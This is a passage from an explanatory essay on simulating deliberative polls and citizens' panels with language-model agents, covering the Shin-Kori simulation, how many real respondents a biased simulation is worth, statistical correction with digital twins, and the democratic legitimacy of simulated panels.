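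Telling agents which side their person had taken in the first survey brought the final results closer to the panel's, and five models now showed small majorities for resuming. But the simulation was mostly repeating the survey data that the researchers had given it. Many agents had favoured the other side after reading the summaries, and 88 to 100 per cent of these, depending on the model, ended on the side they had been told.

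### The same argument from different speakers

Deliberation depends on participants taking one another's arguments seriously. To test whether the agents did this, Jang and colleagues showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the stated source. The table gives the share of agents that switched sides.

| Stated source | GPT-6 Sol | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
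| The agent's own last turn | 92.6% | 80.7–92.6% |
| None | 74.5% | 36.1–91.0% |
| An expert | 33.5% | 14.7–76.3% |
| Another participant | 18.1% | 9.8–57.0% |

In every model, an argument was less effective when it came from another participant than when it had no source. In five of the six, it was also less effective than when it came from an expert. This may help explain why debates and monologues ended so similarly.

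The top row probably has little to do with persuasion, because an agent that sees an argument for halting as its own last statement has reason to infer that it supports halting. The other rows are harder to compare with human behaviour because no people took the same test. Real participants might also trust an expert more than a neighbour, but presumably an anonymous note would not persuade them so much more easily than either.

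### Did the models already know the result?

The poll took place in 2017, so its outcome was probably in the models' training data. When the researchers asked them directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. This would be a serious problem if the simulation had matched the real result, because the models might have reproduced it from training. Instead, the agents reached the opposite conclusion, a more striking failure given that the models could state the correct one.

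Jang and colleagues also repeated the simulation with a fictional plant called Garam. No model's final result came more than two points closer to the real one, and three moved further away. GPT-6 Luna's final share for resuming fell from 45.0 per cent in the original simulation to 18.7 per cent. A model might still have recognised the case, because the summaries kept the real costs and mentioned a real local earthquake. But the large effect of changing a few names is a reason for caution, since a real public's opinion should not depend so heavily on them.

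### Why the comparison is not entirely fair

Five facts are very little to know about a person, and Jang and colleagues did not test agents built from people's interviews or past opinions about energy. Agents built from that data would probably start with opinions closer to the panel's, although GPT-4o's difficulty in the HugAgent tests suggests their opinions might still change at the wrong times.

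The simulated discussion was also much more limited than the real one. Each agent spoke three times, for a few sentences, and there were no moderators, lectures or questions to experts. A human panel that had read only 340 characters per side and exchanged a few remarks might not have reached the same result either. A fuller simulation would better test whether agents can deliberate, but five of the six models already differed from the panel's opinion by a statistically significant margin in the first survey, before the simulated deliberation began.

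Most of the models were small, cheap versions, and the researchers turned off their step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might do better. The test also covered only one poll on one subject. The committee did not release individual records from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the agents that changed their views matched the people who did.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) partly addresses the last point with a second comparison, using America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters. After reading balanced information and deliberating, participants became less hostile towards supporters of the other party by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Personas based on 13 facts about each participant were given a briefing and the same questions. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile by 0.50 points. Those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet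 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real voters. DeepSeek V3's barely changed.

Wali and Tayyab then gave two of the models articles on pasta, gardening and chess instead of the briefing. In both, hostility fell by 0.75 points, more than three times the effect of real deliberation. Like the sealed monologues, this result shows that agents can produce a plausible change of opinion without the experience that is supposed to cause it.

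The agents in this study had only the briefing, while the voters also had discussions, which might explain part of the mismatch. When Wali and Tayyab added a discussion among agents, GPT-5.1's error shrank, but Gemini's change grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change. All five models are now fairly old, so the direction of each one's error is weak evidence about current models. But the errors varied so much that an organiser could not correct for them without first running a real poll.

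### Good manners and shallow reasoning

Both poll tests measure whether agents reach the same opinions as people. *Can LLMs deliberate?* introduced DelibSim in 2026 to test whether agents reason together as people do. It covers 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, using 11 combinations of models and 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In a third of the runs, the agents only answered the surveys, as a baseline.

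The agents scored almost as high as people on discourse quality, which covers things like respect and giving reasons. They averaged 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for people in an earlier European deliberative poll.

To measure reasoning, DelibSim uses the Deliberative Reason Index. Members of a group rate a list of considerations, such as "healthcare should cost people less if they earn less", and rank a few policies. For each pair of members, one correlation measures how alike they are on the considerations (C), and another how alike they are on the policies (P). The index is based on the gap between the two:

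DRI = 1 − 2 × average over all pairs of |correlation(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − correlation(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

Suppose two people have a correlation of 0.6 on the considerations but only 0.1 on the policies. The gap is 0.5, which gives an index of 0. If discussion helps them see what their shared concerns imply, and the policy correlation rises to 0.4, the index rises to 0.6. Two people can also score the maximum of 1 without agreeing, for example with a correlation of −0.5 on both lists, because they disagree about policy as much as about what matters.

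*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports that the index rose by an average of 0.099 in the human assemblies. Among agents it rose by about 0.029, and only when their instructions spelled out how to deliberate well. The gain was largest on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, while the index fell on contested subjects such as begging and health reform. The results for single topics are tentative because there were only 12 topics, but the pattern is discouraging, since deliberation matters most on contested subjects.

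The agents also disagreed much less than the humans before discussion. The average distance between members' survey answers was 18.8 in the human groups and 6.5 among agents. Discussion reduced the distance by 1.2 in the human groups and slightly increased it among agents.

An obvious remedy is to give the agents more varied views. In a pilot with 60 deliberations, Flechtner sorted real assembly members' survey answers into five clusters per topic and wrote a persona for each cluster. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, yet the index did not improve. People in the real assemblies had come to agree more about considerations and especially about policies, while the agents came to agree more only about considerations. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so better personas might still work. Veri sets out to test a similar approach in *Testing LLMs as Discursive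 Agents in Deliberative Processes*, asking whether models based on how real assembly members reason can supply perspectives that a small forum lacks.

Flechtner describes a study with results more favourable to the models. Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave the index's surveys to 54 models and compared their answers with those of 526 assembly members. People scored higher on average (0.34 against 0.18), but 31 of the models performed about as well as people across all the cases. Newer models and those with step-by-step reasoning were not consistently better, which makes it less likely that stronger models alone would have fixed the Shin-Kori simulation.

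### What gets lost in agents' discussions

The sealed monologues suggest that discussion has little effect on which side agents end up on, but it may have a larger effect on what they say. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke the background to 1,754 moral dilemmas and news issues into short factual statements and marked those that could change how someone judged the issue. They gave each agent some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After each of three rounds, they checked which facts still appeared in any agent's answer.

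The agents had lost between 22 and 72 per cent of the important facts by the end, depending on the model, the type of issue and who could read whose messages. GPT-4.1, the oldest of the three models, always lost more than half, while Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost between 22 and 38 per cent. On news issues, GPT-4.1's agents lost 19.2 per cent when they wrote three rounds without interacting and 67.8 per cent when they discussed the issue, so most of the loss came from the discussion.

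The agents tended to keep general claims and lose specific ones. The group's final judgment was wrong in 19.2 per cent of the cases that a single model with all the facts had judged correctly. Some loss is harmless, because any good summary leaves things out. Wan and colleagues also did not measure how many facts human groups drop.

The agents' positions also converged, usually towards the answer that the same model gave when asked directly (a match of 59 to 76 per cent). Agents in DelibSim instead moved slightly apart, but the two studies started from different levels of agreement. Wan and colleagues gave agents opposing positions on a yes-or-no question, which left plenty of room to converge. DelibSim's agents mostly agreed from the start, and its measure covers dozens of survey items, on which small random changes could easily increase the distance.

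Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but did not reliably preserve the facts. Mixing models from three companies helped more, preserving 60 per cent of the important facts, compared with 36 per cent for a mix of three OpenAI models. An organiser could also keep a separate list of facts that every agent must consult, a remedy that Wan and colleagues propose but have not tested.

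### Predicting a public or surfacing arguments

Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated deliberation should not be used to predict a public's opinion. They find it more promising as a way to surface arguments and perspectives for people to examine. GPT-6 Sol's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three quarters gave reasons for both sides. A list of these arguments can be useful even if the agents hold some of them more or less often than the public does. Flechtner similarly accepts language models as tools that help people reason, but not as participants whose conclusions count in their own right.

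*DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of real people, offers some support for this. Participants talked with a language model about questions from two earlier deliberative polls, in 4,088 conversations. Their average changes of opinion were significantly associated with those in the original polls, which was not the case for people who discussed an unrelated topic. Models can evidently present considerations that move people in roughly the same direction as deliberation does. But the conversations made people's views more spread out, whereas the polls had brought them closer together. The study also measured changes in real people's opinions, so it does not show that agents could have replaced them.

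Researchers would need a separate test of how well the agents surface arguments. Jang and colleagues could not run one because the surveys recorded people's opinions but not their reasons. The test would have to compare the agents' arguments with those that people make, especially those that only a few people make, because agents from the same demographic group gave such similar answers. It is also unclear whether the agents need to talk to one another, since the monologues scored at least as well as the debates for justification. An organiser who reads only the end of a discussion may also miss facts that the agents mentioned earlier and then dropped.

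Many members of the Shin-Kori panel seem to have favoured finishing the two reactors and then reducing the country's use of nuclear power. This combination would have been the most useful idea for the simulation to produce, but it could not do so because the agents could only choose between resuming and halting construction. Agents given a broader question might have suggested it, and the organisers could then have asked the panel about it.

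## How many real people a simulated sample is worth

The simulated Shin-Kori panel had 498 agents. Running 50,000 would have cost little but made almost no difference to the panel's accuracy, because the extra agents would have come from the same model and shared its bias, although a pollster would normally expect a very precise result from 50,000 respondents. Simple statistics show how little the extra agents add and how many randomly chosen people would give an estimate as accurate as the simulated panel's.

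### Why more agents stop helping

Suppose a share p of the population supports a proposal, and an organiser asks a simple random sample of n people. The share of supporters in the sample will miss p by a different amount each time. Statisticians measure this by the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared misses over many samples:

error of a random sample = p(1 − p)/n

The square root of the error gives the size of a typical miss. If p is 0.5 and n is 100, the error is 0.0025 and a typical miss is 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

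A simulation with m agents has a second source of error:

error of a simulation = b² + q(1 − q)/m

Here q is the share of supporters that the model would produce with unlimited agents, and b is its bias, q − p. The last term comes from random variation among agents and shrinks as m grows, but b² stays the same. If real support is 50 per cent and q is 60 per cent, the typical error is 11.1 points with 100 agents, 10.1 with 1,000 and 10.0 with a million. With a million agents, the usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.1 points, so the organiser would report support of 60 per cent, plus or minus 0.1, when it is actually 50.

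With unlimited agents, only b² remains. A random sample has the same error when p(1 − p)/n = b², which gives:

n = p(1 − p)/b²

On an evenly split question, this works out as follows:

| Bias of the simulation | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 625 people |
| 5 points | 100 people |
| 10 points | 25 people |
| 31 points | about 3 people |

The last row uses the average gap between personas and national surveys in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. This average only roughly approximates b, because each question has its own bias. The personas were 11 points off on environmental penalties, which made them worth about 21 people, but 45 points off on economic support for families, which made them worth about one. Averaging the gaps also makes the simulation look slightly better than it was, because large gaps count for more once they are squared.

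High accuracy for individuals does not make up for bias. If 100 residents are evenly split and a model is right about 90 of them but wrongly counts the other ten as supporters, it is worth a sample of only 25 real people. Prediction errors can also distort comparisons between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a test in which researchers used predictions that were 90 per cent accurate to estimate the relationship between two variables. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

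### Human panels are biased too

It would be unfair to compare a biased simulation only with a perfect random sample. People decline invitations and drop out, and many studies rely on students or online volunteers. If a panel of n people has a bias of h, its error is h² + p(1 − p)/n, so it is worth:

p(1 − p) / (h² + p(1 − p)/n)

On an evenly split question, a panel of 500 people with a bias of 5 points is worth about 83 randomly chosen people. Recruiting more people in the same way can never raise that above 100. A simulation with a bias below about 5.5 points would give a better estimate than this panel.

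Some open consultations would be even easier for a simulation to beat. In the earlier example of unequal turnout, residents were evenly split, but the vote showed a two-thirds majority. That bias of almost 17 points makes the vote worth about nine people, however high the turnout. A simulation that was off by 10 points would be more accurate.

In the Shin-Kori case, however, the simulations ended 10 to 29 points away from the real panel. If the panel's result was right, the simulations were worth between 3 and 24 people. The panel was not a perfect sample either, since fewer than a third of those surveyed were willing to join. But the effect of dropout can be bounded. If all 29 members who missed the final vote had taken the same side, support for resuming construction would have been between 56 and 62 per cent. There is no similar way to bound a simulation's bias without asking people.

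### Estimates for real language models

In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) developed a way to estimate a model's worth in human respondents from questions that people have already answered. They had eight language models take on various profiles and answer 385 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and 412 school mathematics questions.

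Their method looks for the point at which more simulated answers start to give false confidence. For each question, it builds a confidence interval from the first few simulated answers and checks whether the interval contains the real average. With few answers, the interval is wide and usually contains it. As the number of answers grows, the interval narrows around the model's average and starts to miss the real one. In one illustration, the real share is 40 per cent and the model's is 60, and the interval no longer contains the real share once it uses about 18 answers. The method picks the largest number of answers at which the intervals still contain the real average for enough questions. It deliberately widens the intervals by a known factor, so it divides the result by that factor to get the number of real people the model is worth.

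Huang and colleagues compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. A model worth 58 people behaves as if it contained 58 randomly chosen members of the public and passed each question to one of them at random. Asking it a million times would only tell us more about those 58 people.

The best model on the Pew questions, GPT-4o, was worth about 58 people. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly split question. On the mathematics questions, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. These models are now old, but the newest, GPT-5 mini, did not rank in the top three on the Pew questions, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The "hidden people" interpretation is less certain for the Pew questions, because the proof covers yes-or-no answers and these questions had five options.

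The study of digital twins by Peng and colleagues points to an even smaller number. The twins' average answer differed from people's by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome. For answers on any scale, the equivalent sample is the variance divided by b², which here is 1/0.352², or about 8 people. (Peng and colleagues round this to 10.)

Other researchers report much larger numbers, but for a different measure. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) estimated how many people's data a conventional statistical model would need to predict individuals as well as a language model does. In a long-running US household survey, the number ranged from about 20 for hourly wages to about 600 for home ownership. On a similar test, Peng and colleagues' twins matched a conventional model trained on about 200 people's answers when measured by correlation, and about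 75 people's when measured by accuracy.

The same twins can therefore be worth 8 people or 200, depending on what they are used for. A conventional model needs a lot of data because it has to learn from scratch how answers vary with people's characteristics. Eight people are enough for a rough average, so the smaller number applies when an organiser wants to know what share of the public supports a policy.

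### Correcting the twins with real answers

Organisers can question some people, measure how far their simulated twins' answers differ from theirs, and use the result to correct the answers of a much larger set of twins. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies it to studies that combine people and language models, treating people's answers as the gold standard.

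Suppose an organiser asks 500 randomly chosen residents about a bus lane, and 54 per cent are in favour. Among the simulated twins of those 500 people, 62 per cent are in favour, which is 8 points too high. Among the twins of 50,000 other residents, 65 per cent are in favour. Subtracting the 8 points gives a corrected estimate of 57 per cent. This is higher than 54 because support is 3 points lower among the first group of twins than among the second, which suggests that the 500 people happened to include slightly too few supporters.

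A more general version gives the twins a weight, λ:

estimate = people's average + λ × (other twins' average − average for the twins of those questioned)

In the example, a λ of 1 gives 54 + (65 − 62) = 57, while a λ of 0 leaves out the twins and gives 54. The twins' bias cancels out because it affects both of their averages. If every twin were another 10 points too favourable, the averages would be 75 and 72, and the difference would still be 3.

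The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins. The twins account for a share r² of the variation in people's answers, so the 500 people only have to settle the rest. With many twins and the best choice of λ, n people count as:

n/(1 − r²)

| Correlation (r) | What 500 people count as | People needed to match 500 without twins |
|---|---|---|
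| 0.2 | 521 | 480 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 375 |
| 0.7 | 980 | 255 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 | 95 |

When a yes-or-no question splits people evenly and twins err equally often in each direction, twins that are right 60 per cent of the time have a correlation of 0.2 with people's real answers. Twins that are right 85 per cent of the time have a correlation of 0.7. Peng and colleagues' twins had an average correlation of about 0.2, so they would add the equivalent of 21 people to a survey of 500.

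Adding more twins eventually adds little here too. If r is 0.7, 500 extra twins make 500 real people count as 662, 5,000 make them count as 902, and 50,000 make them count as 971. No number of twins takes them past 980. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that no other formula for estimating an average can get around this limit, at least when both answers and predictions are yes or no.

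The weight λ also matters. If the twins' answers vary as much as people's and r is only 0.2, the best λ is also about 0.2. Trusting the twins fully, with a λ of 1, would add so much noise that 500 people would count as only 313, so the organiser would do better to ignore the twins.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that randomly swapping the twins' answers among people would leave the average unchanged but remove any gain in precision. A simulation with a perfect average might therefore save no interviews, while one whose average is 30 points too high could save many if its error is the same for everyone.

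### How much the correction has gained so far

Adding simulated answers to human ones has improved precision only modestly. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects*, the result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone. The same review reports gains of up to 14 per cent in another study, which used 100 human answers per correction. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) finds that a small number of human answers can reduce the bias of a simulated survey, which may be more valuable than the gain in precision.

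Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys, one of opinions and one of health. They used background data from a much larger government survey to predict answers for people who had not been asked the questions. Conventional models trained on survey data made the samples count as 7 to 12 per cent larger, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.26 to 0.33. Language models helped less. Gains were generally smaller for opinions than for health, which is discouraging for political uses of the method.

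Better models may increase r, but Wang and colleagues found that newer models and more detailed personal data did not reliably reduce the number of people needed. Small human samples often did not produce a stable gain, partly because the organiser has to use the same few people to measure the twins' errors. People also answer inconsistently, which limits how high r can go.

Even if the predictions are good, most of the money should go on people. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives an example with invented data and a budget of $5,000, where human answers cost $5 each and predictions cost one cent. The best plan buys answers from 970 people and spends $150 on predictions. It is about as precise as a survey of 1,900 people, while spending the whole budget on human answers would buy only 1,000. But the invented predictions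 correlate with the answers at about 0.64 and 0.77, far above what Peng and colleagues found.

Detailed twins also take up people's time. Peng and colleagues' twins required 145 minutes of surveys per person, so 10,000 of them would require about 24,000 hours. This would make sense only if organisers could reuse the twins for many questions. Twins based on census data take no extra time but tend to have lower correlations.

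Correcting the overall average may not correct the results for each group. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of the population, a sample of 500 will include about 25 of its members. Their answers alone have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and simulated twins that predict people's answers poorly will barely reduce it. An organiser who wants a more precise estimate for that minority needs to question more of its members.

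### Estimating opinions after deliberation

All these calculations are harder to apply to a simulated deliberation, because its bias is unknown unless real people deliberate on the same question. An ordinary survey can show how well agents match people's existing opinions, but not how well they match the opinions people reach after hearing evidence and arguing. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) argues more generally that success on some tasks is not enough evidence that a model will succeed on related ones.

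An organiser could try to estimate the bias from earlier deliberations, as Huang and colleagues do from earlier survey questions. This assumes that the new question resembles the earlier ones, and it requires many of them. In the worst case, the intervals' success rate can fall below the target by roughly √(2/m), where m is the number of earlier questions. Keeping this shortfall to 5 percentage points would take 800 questions. With 12, the number of assembly topics in DelibSim, the shortfall could be as much as 41 points, so intervals meant to be right 95 per cent of the time might be right only 54 per cent.

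The other option is to convene a real panel and use it to correct the simulation. This would work in principle, but it saves little unless the twins are accurate. For a panel of 500, an r of 0.2 would save 20 places, or 32 of 800 person-days, since a deliberative poll lasts 1.6 days on average. An r of 0.7 would save 392 person-days, but nobody has shown that twins can predict people's opinions after deliberation that well.

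The formulas also assume that people's answers are independent, but members of a discussion group influence one another. If answers within groups of ten have a correlation of 0.05, 500 people count as about 345 independent ones, before any correction with twins. An organiser who ignored this would overestimate the precision of both the panel and the corrected simulation.

None of this measures how useful a simulation is for finding arguments that a small human panel can easily miss. If 1 per cent of the population would raise a particular point, the chance that a random assembly of 90 includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A single agent might supply a point the assembly missed. But adding agents helps only if they raise different points, and personas with similar profiles tend to answer alike, so the ten-thousandth agent may add nothing new.

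## The proposal to simulate a citizens' panel, and whether its results could be legitimate

Since extra agents add so little, a simulated panel can be small. Rountree and Gastil describe one with ten members that anyone with a chatbot can run, in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (Journal of Deliberative Democracy, 2026). They recommend using simulations to supplement human judgment, not to make decisions. Their proposal still raises the question of how much weight a government could properly give to a panel with no human members.

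### Ten personas and a list of prompts

The article includes a set of prompts, and Rountree and Gastil tried the procedure with GPT-4o on mental health in schools:

1. The model invents ten participants with different stakes in the issue. The user asks which important perspectives are missing, and the model revises the list.
2. The user splits the participants into two groups and pastes in background information.
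3. Each group discusses which values are at stake, and the model merges the two lists.
4. The user reshuffles the groups. Each one proposes ten policy options, and the model merges these too.
5. After another reshuffle, the groups discuss the pros, cons and trade-offs of every option.
6. Each participant ranks the options.

The resulting report can help people weigh the issue for themselves. In the school example, a counsellor wanted faster help for pupils in crisis, while a parent worried about who would see the records.

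One model writes every part, so the result is closer to a script than to the debates between separate agents in the Shin-Kori simulation. The user also asks for ten people who differ from one another, not ten who represent the population. The final rankings therefore don't show how many real people would support an option. The useful part of the output is the list of options and arguments.

Rountree and Gastil leave open whether a model can simulate the harder parts of deliberation, such as reaching good judgments. They suggest comparing the personas' arguments with interviews and public debate to see what is missing, comparing opinion shifts in simulated groups with those in experiments on people, and checking whether irrelevant details change the outcome. The Shin-Kori simulation did badly on this last kind of check, because renaming the power plant changed some of the results.

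### Seventy-two hours to respond to an outbreak

Human panels are usually too slow for an emergency. Oregon held an online citizens' assembly on recovery from COVID-19 in July and August 2020, only months after the virus reached the state. By then, disputes about public safety and personal liberty were already intense.

Rountree and Gastil imagine a public health official in New Zealand who prepares for the next pandemic by testing prompts that describe the country's communities and their history. When the World Health Organization warns of a new virus, the official adds the details and has a model simulate a deliberation about the measures that caused conflict last time, such as quarantine, travel restrictions and contact tracing. The model produces a transcript within minutes and a five-page summary, which the official spends an hour editing. Community groups then comment on it during the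 first 72 hours.

Most of the 72 hours therefore goes to hearing from people, and the simulation supplies a draft for them to react to. The draft could make their comments more focused, but it could also narrow them, since people who receive a list of five concerns may discuss only those five. The official could reduce this risk by asking the groups an open question before sending them the draft.

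An official who wanted to know how many people would support a measure would have better options than a simulation. On an evenly split question, a simulation with a bias of ten points is only about as accurate as a poll of 25 randomly chosen people, and a health ministry could telephone many more than that in 72 hours. A government could also recruit a standing panel in advance and consult it quickly through a system like the Habermas Machine.

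Most of the other uses are less sensitive. A trainee facilitator could interrupt a simulated discussion, see how the participants react, read their ratings of the session and try again with the same group. Teachers could give students practice in deliberating, and researchers could use simulations to develop hypotheses. In a class whose members all think alike, a persona could offer a different view. Rountree and Gastil would allow this only where little is at stake, and never as a substitute for recruiting marginalised people.

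They call fully replacing human deliberation an "anti-democratic shortcut", a term they take from the philosopher Cristina Lafont, because decision-makers would have to defer blindly to a computer program. Yet they also suggest that organisations short of money, including local governments, could use simulations instead of a citizens' assembly or deliberative poll. It is hard to call this use a supplement to human deliberation. Because a simulation costs almost nothing compared with a citizens' assembly, almost any council could say that it cannot afford the assembly.

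### The case for simulating a panel

The best argument for giving simulations some weight starts from the deliberative poll. Fishkin asks governments to consider what the public would think if it had deliberated, although almost nobody in the public has. If this hypothetical opinion is what matters, methods of finding it should be judged only by their accuracy, and a simulation as accurate as a deliberative poll would deserve the same weight.

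At present, only a real deliberation can show how accurate a simulation is. The simulated Shin-Kori panels reached the opposite conclusion to the real one. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* argues against using simulated participants in place of the public in policy decisions.

Another argument comes from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who argued in *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000) that because people in a large society cannot all talk to one another, they can partly compensate by imagining themselves in others' positions. Goodin and Simon Niemeyer later found that members of an Australian citizens' jury changed their views more while taking in information than during their formal discussions. If imagining other people's views can partly replace hearing from them, a simulation could supply views that a reader would not have thought of.

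But this argument applies only to simulations that somebody reads. In Goodin's account, the person who imagines the other side then judges the issue, and judges it better for having done so. If an official only passes on the simulated panel's conclusion, nobody has considered anyone else's position.

The most practical argument for simulating a panel is that the alternative is often no consultation, or one with no visible effect. *Lost in Translation* (2025) describes a public consultation on open-source AI by the NTIA, a US government agency. An NTIA official said the agency had "listened to concerns", but its report neither shared the comments nor showed how they had shaped its contents. Good processes are also scarce. *New Paper*, by DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, puts the number of such processes worldwide at over 1,000. It also warns that the efficiencies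 that make AI attractive could undermine the purpose of deliberation.

Even after a poor consultation, though, people can show that they objected and complain that they were ignored, as those who wrote to the NTIA can. Australia's government did better in 2024, when it published a report matching concerns from its own AI consultation to planned measures, so anyone who had commented could check the match. A simulated concern has no author who can complain or check. Comparing simulation with no consultation also makes sense only if officials would otherwise have consulted nobody, and a cheap simulation could itself become their reason for not asking people.

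### Deference to a panel that nobody attended

Lafont's objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) applies to human panels too. She argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can come to see the laws they must obey as reasonable, and that this requires public argument. Members of a minipublic learn things and may change their minds, so people outside it cannot assume that they would have reached the same conclusion. A government that expects them to accept that conclusion anyway is asking for blind deference.

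People can at least ask members of a human panel what persuaded them. An agent can also give an explanation when asked, but the sealed-monologue tests showed that the arguments in a transcript may have had little to do with why an agent changed sides.

Perfect accuracy would not remove the problem. Suppose a simulation correctly predicted that 60 per cent of citizens would support a law after deliberating. Those citizens have not deliberated, and many may oppose the law now. Similarly, a surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation after hearing the facts still does not have the patient's consent.

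However, doctors do act on such predictions when a patient is unconscious. By the same reasoning, an accurate prediction of public opinion might help justify a temporary measure in an emergency, but only until the government has time to ask the public.

### Who authorised the agents, and who answers for them

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), a standard work of political theory, distinguishes between resembling people and acting for them. A panel of simulated agents with the right mix of ages, regions and opinions could at best resemble the public. In Pitkin's account, acting for people means acting in their interest and responding to them. The public did not appoint the simulated agents and cannot correct them.

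A parliament could authorise simulated panels by law, which would answer part of the objection. Elected authorities also commission human minipublics, whose members are not chosen by voters. But Pitkin regarded authorisation as only part of representation, because a representative with full authority can still ignore the people they represent.

Defenders can reply that the agents need not be accountable as long as the minister who uses them is. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, explain why this may fail in practice. The developer, the commissioning body and the policymaker can each blame the others, but people who challenge the decision in court need to trace it to someone identifiable.

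Simulations are also easy to repeat. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, warn that political parties may commission simulations until one gives the answer they want, which they call "results shopping". If each run is equally likely to go either way, the chance that at least one of five runs favours a particular side is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. An official could also try different models or prompts. Holding five deliberative polls and hiding four of them would be much harder. Rountree and Gastil want organisers to disclose how many times they ran a simulation, which would help if outsiders could verify the number.

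### What citizens would no longer learn

Deliberation also changes the people who take part. Rountree and Gastil cite evidence that it can increase their knowledge, political trust and concern for the public good, and they accept that a simulation without people will have none of these effects. But even a human minipublic has these effects on very few people. For example, only about one South Korean in 100,000 sat on the Shin-Kori panel. People outside a panel may learn from hearing about it, and Rountree and Gastil suggest they might also learn from watching a simulation, but nobody has shown this.

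Oleart and Palomo (2025) think in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* that the focus on minipublics is too narrow. They want democracy to rely on mass politics and collective actors, and they argue that technological fixes distract people from asking whether minipublics are desirable at all. On this view, simulating a panel would cheaply reproduce an institution that already leaves out nearly everyone.

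In the workshop draft *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) argues that AI tools that only collect and analyse citizens' input cannot satisfy deliberative democrats, even if they consult people repeatedly. According to deliberative theory, people who lose a vote have reason to accept the result partly because they argued their case and others took it seriously. By this standard, Polis and the Habermas Machine fall short because participants never answer one another, and a simulation falls further short because citizens give it no input.

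Pressly then imagines an ideal AI deliberator that is patient, well informed and equally available to everyone, and argues that even this AI could not be a citizen's partner in democratic deliberation. Two citizens could have been in each other's position, and both must live under the law they are discussing. However capable the program is, a user can close it at will and no court can punish it.

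Pressly's argument gives good reason to exclude agents from membership, and so from any count of votes, but people can still use them as a source of material, including arguments. Members of an assembly can likewise weigh a foreign expert's testimony without treating the expert as a member, even though the expert may not live under the country's laws either.

Pressly also worries that people who get used to quick, reasonable machines will lose patience with fellow citizens and lose practice in judging arguments. The evidence for this is indirect. In one study Pressly cites, students who wrote essays with a language model became less inclined to evaluate its output. Other studies found that AI moderation made participants more tolerant of opposing views, but Pressly replies that they may tolerate those views only after a machine has rephrased them.

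If only officials read the simulations, it is officials who may lose skills. Novelli and colleagues raise this concern about party strategists. If simulated focus groups take hours and human ones take weeks, campaigns under pressure will choose the simulation, and their staff may forget how to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm.

### Speaking for marginalised groups

Models often portray minorities as stereotypes, though better models might do this less. Luo and colleagues argue that the harm goes beyond inaccuracy, because a simulation can present existing inequality as a technical finding. Such a finding seems more neutral than an official's opinion and may become the baseline for later models. Historical data may be a poor way to check a simulation, because records of how a group behaved also reflect how the authorities treated it.

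Greater accuracy could also make some harms worse. A government could use a simulation of immigrants to design better services, or to find the most effective way of deporting them. A more accurate simulation would work better for both purposes.

Human minipublics can fail marginalised people too, by not recruiting them or by letting other members talk over them. But in a human panel, a member whom the others misunderstand can object. A simulated perspective is useful if it prompts organisers to find the people concerned, but harmful if it makes organisers feel they have already done so.

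### What perfect accuracy would fix

| Objection | Would perfect accuracy answer it? | Does it apply to human minipublics? |
|---|---|---|
| The result may differ from what the public would think | Yes | Yes, but sampling theory helps to estimate the error |
| Outsiders must defer to a conclusion they did not reach | No | Yes |
| The people represented did not authorise it | No | Partly, though members speak for themselves |
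| It is unclear who answers for the result | No | Partly, though members can explain their views |
| Citizens do not learn or change their minds | No | Yes, for almost everyone outside the panel |
| Participants are not fellow citizens who live under the law | No | No |
| It may harm marginalised groups | Partly, but it could make misuse easier | Yes, if recruitment or moderation is poor |

Most of the objections still hold because they concern what people have done rather than what they would think. Anyone who objects to simulations on the grounds of deference or the loss of learning must also explain why those objections do not rule out minipublics. A common answer is that minipublics only give advice. Simulations could also be limited to giving advice, but a simulated panel has no members who can defend that advice in the public debate that follows.

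### The "AI penalty"

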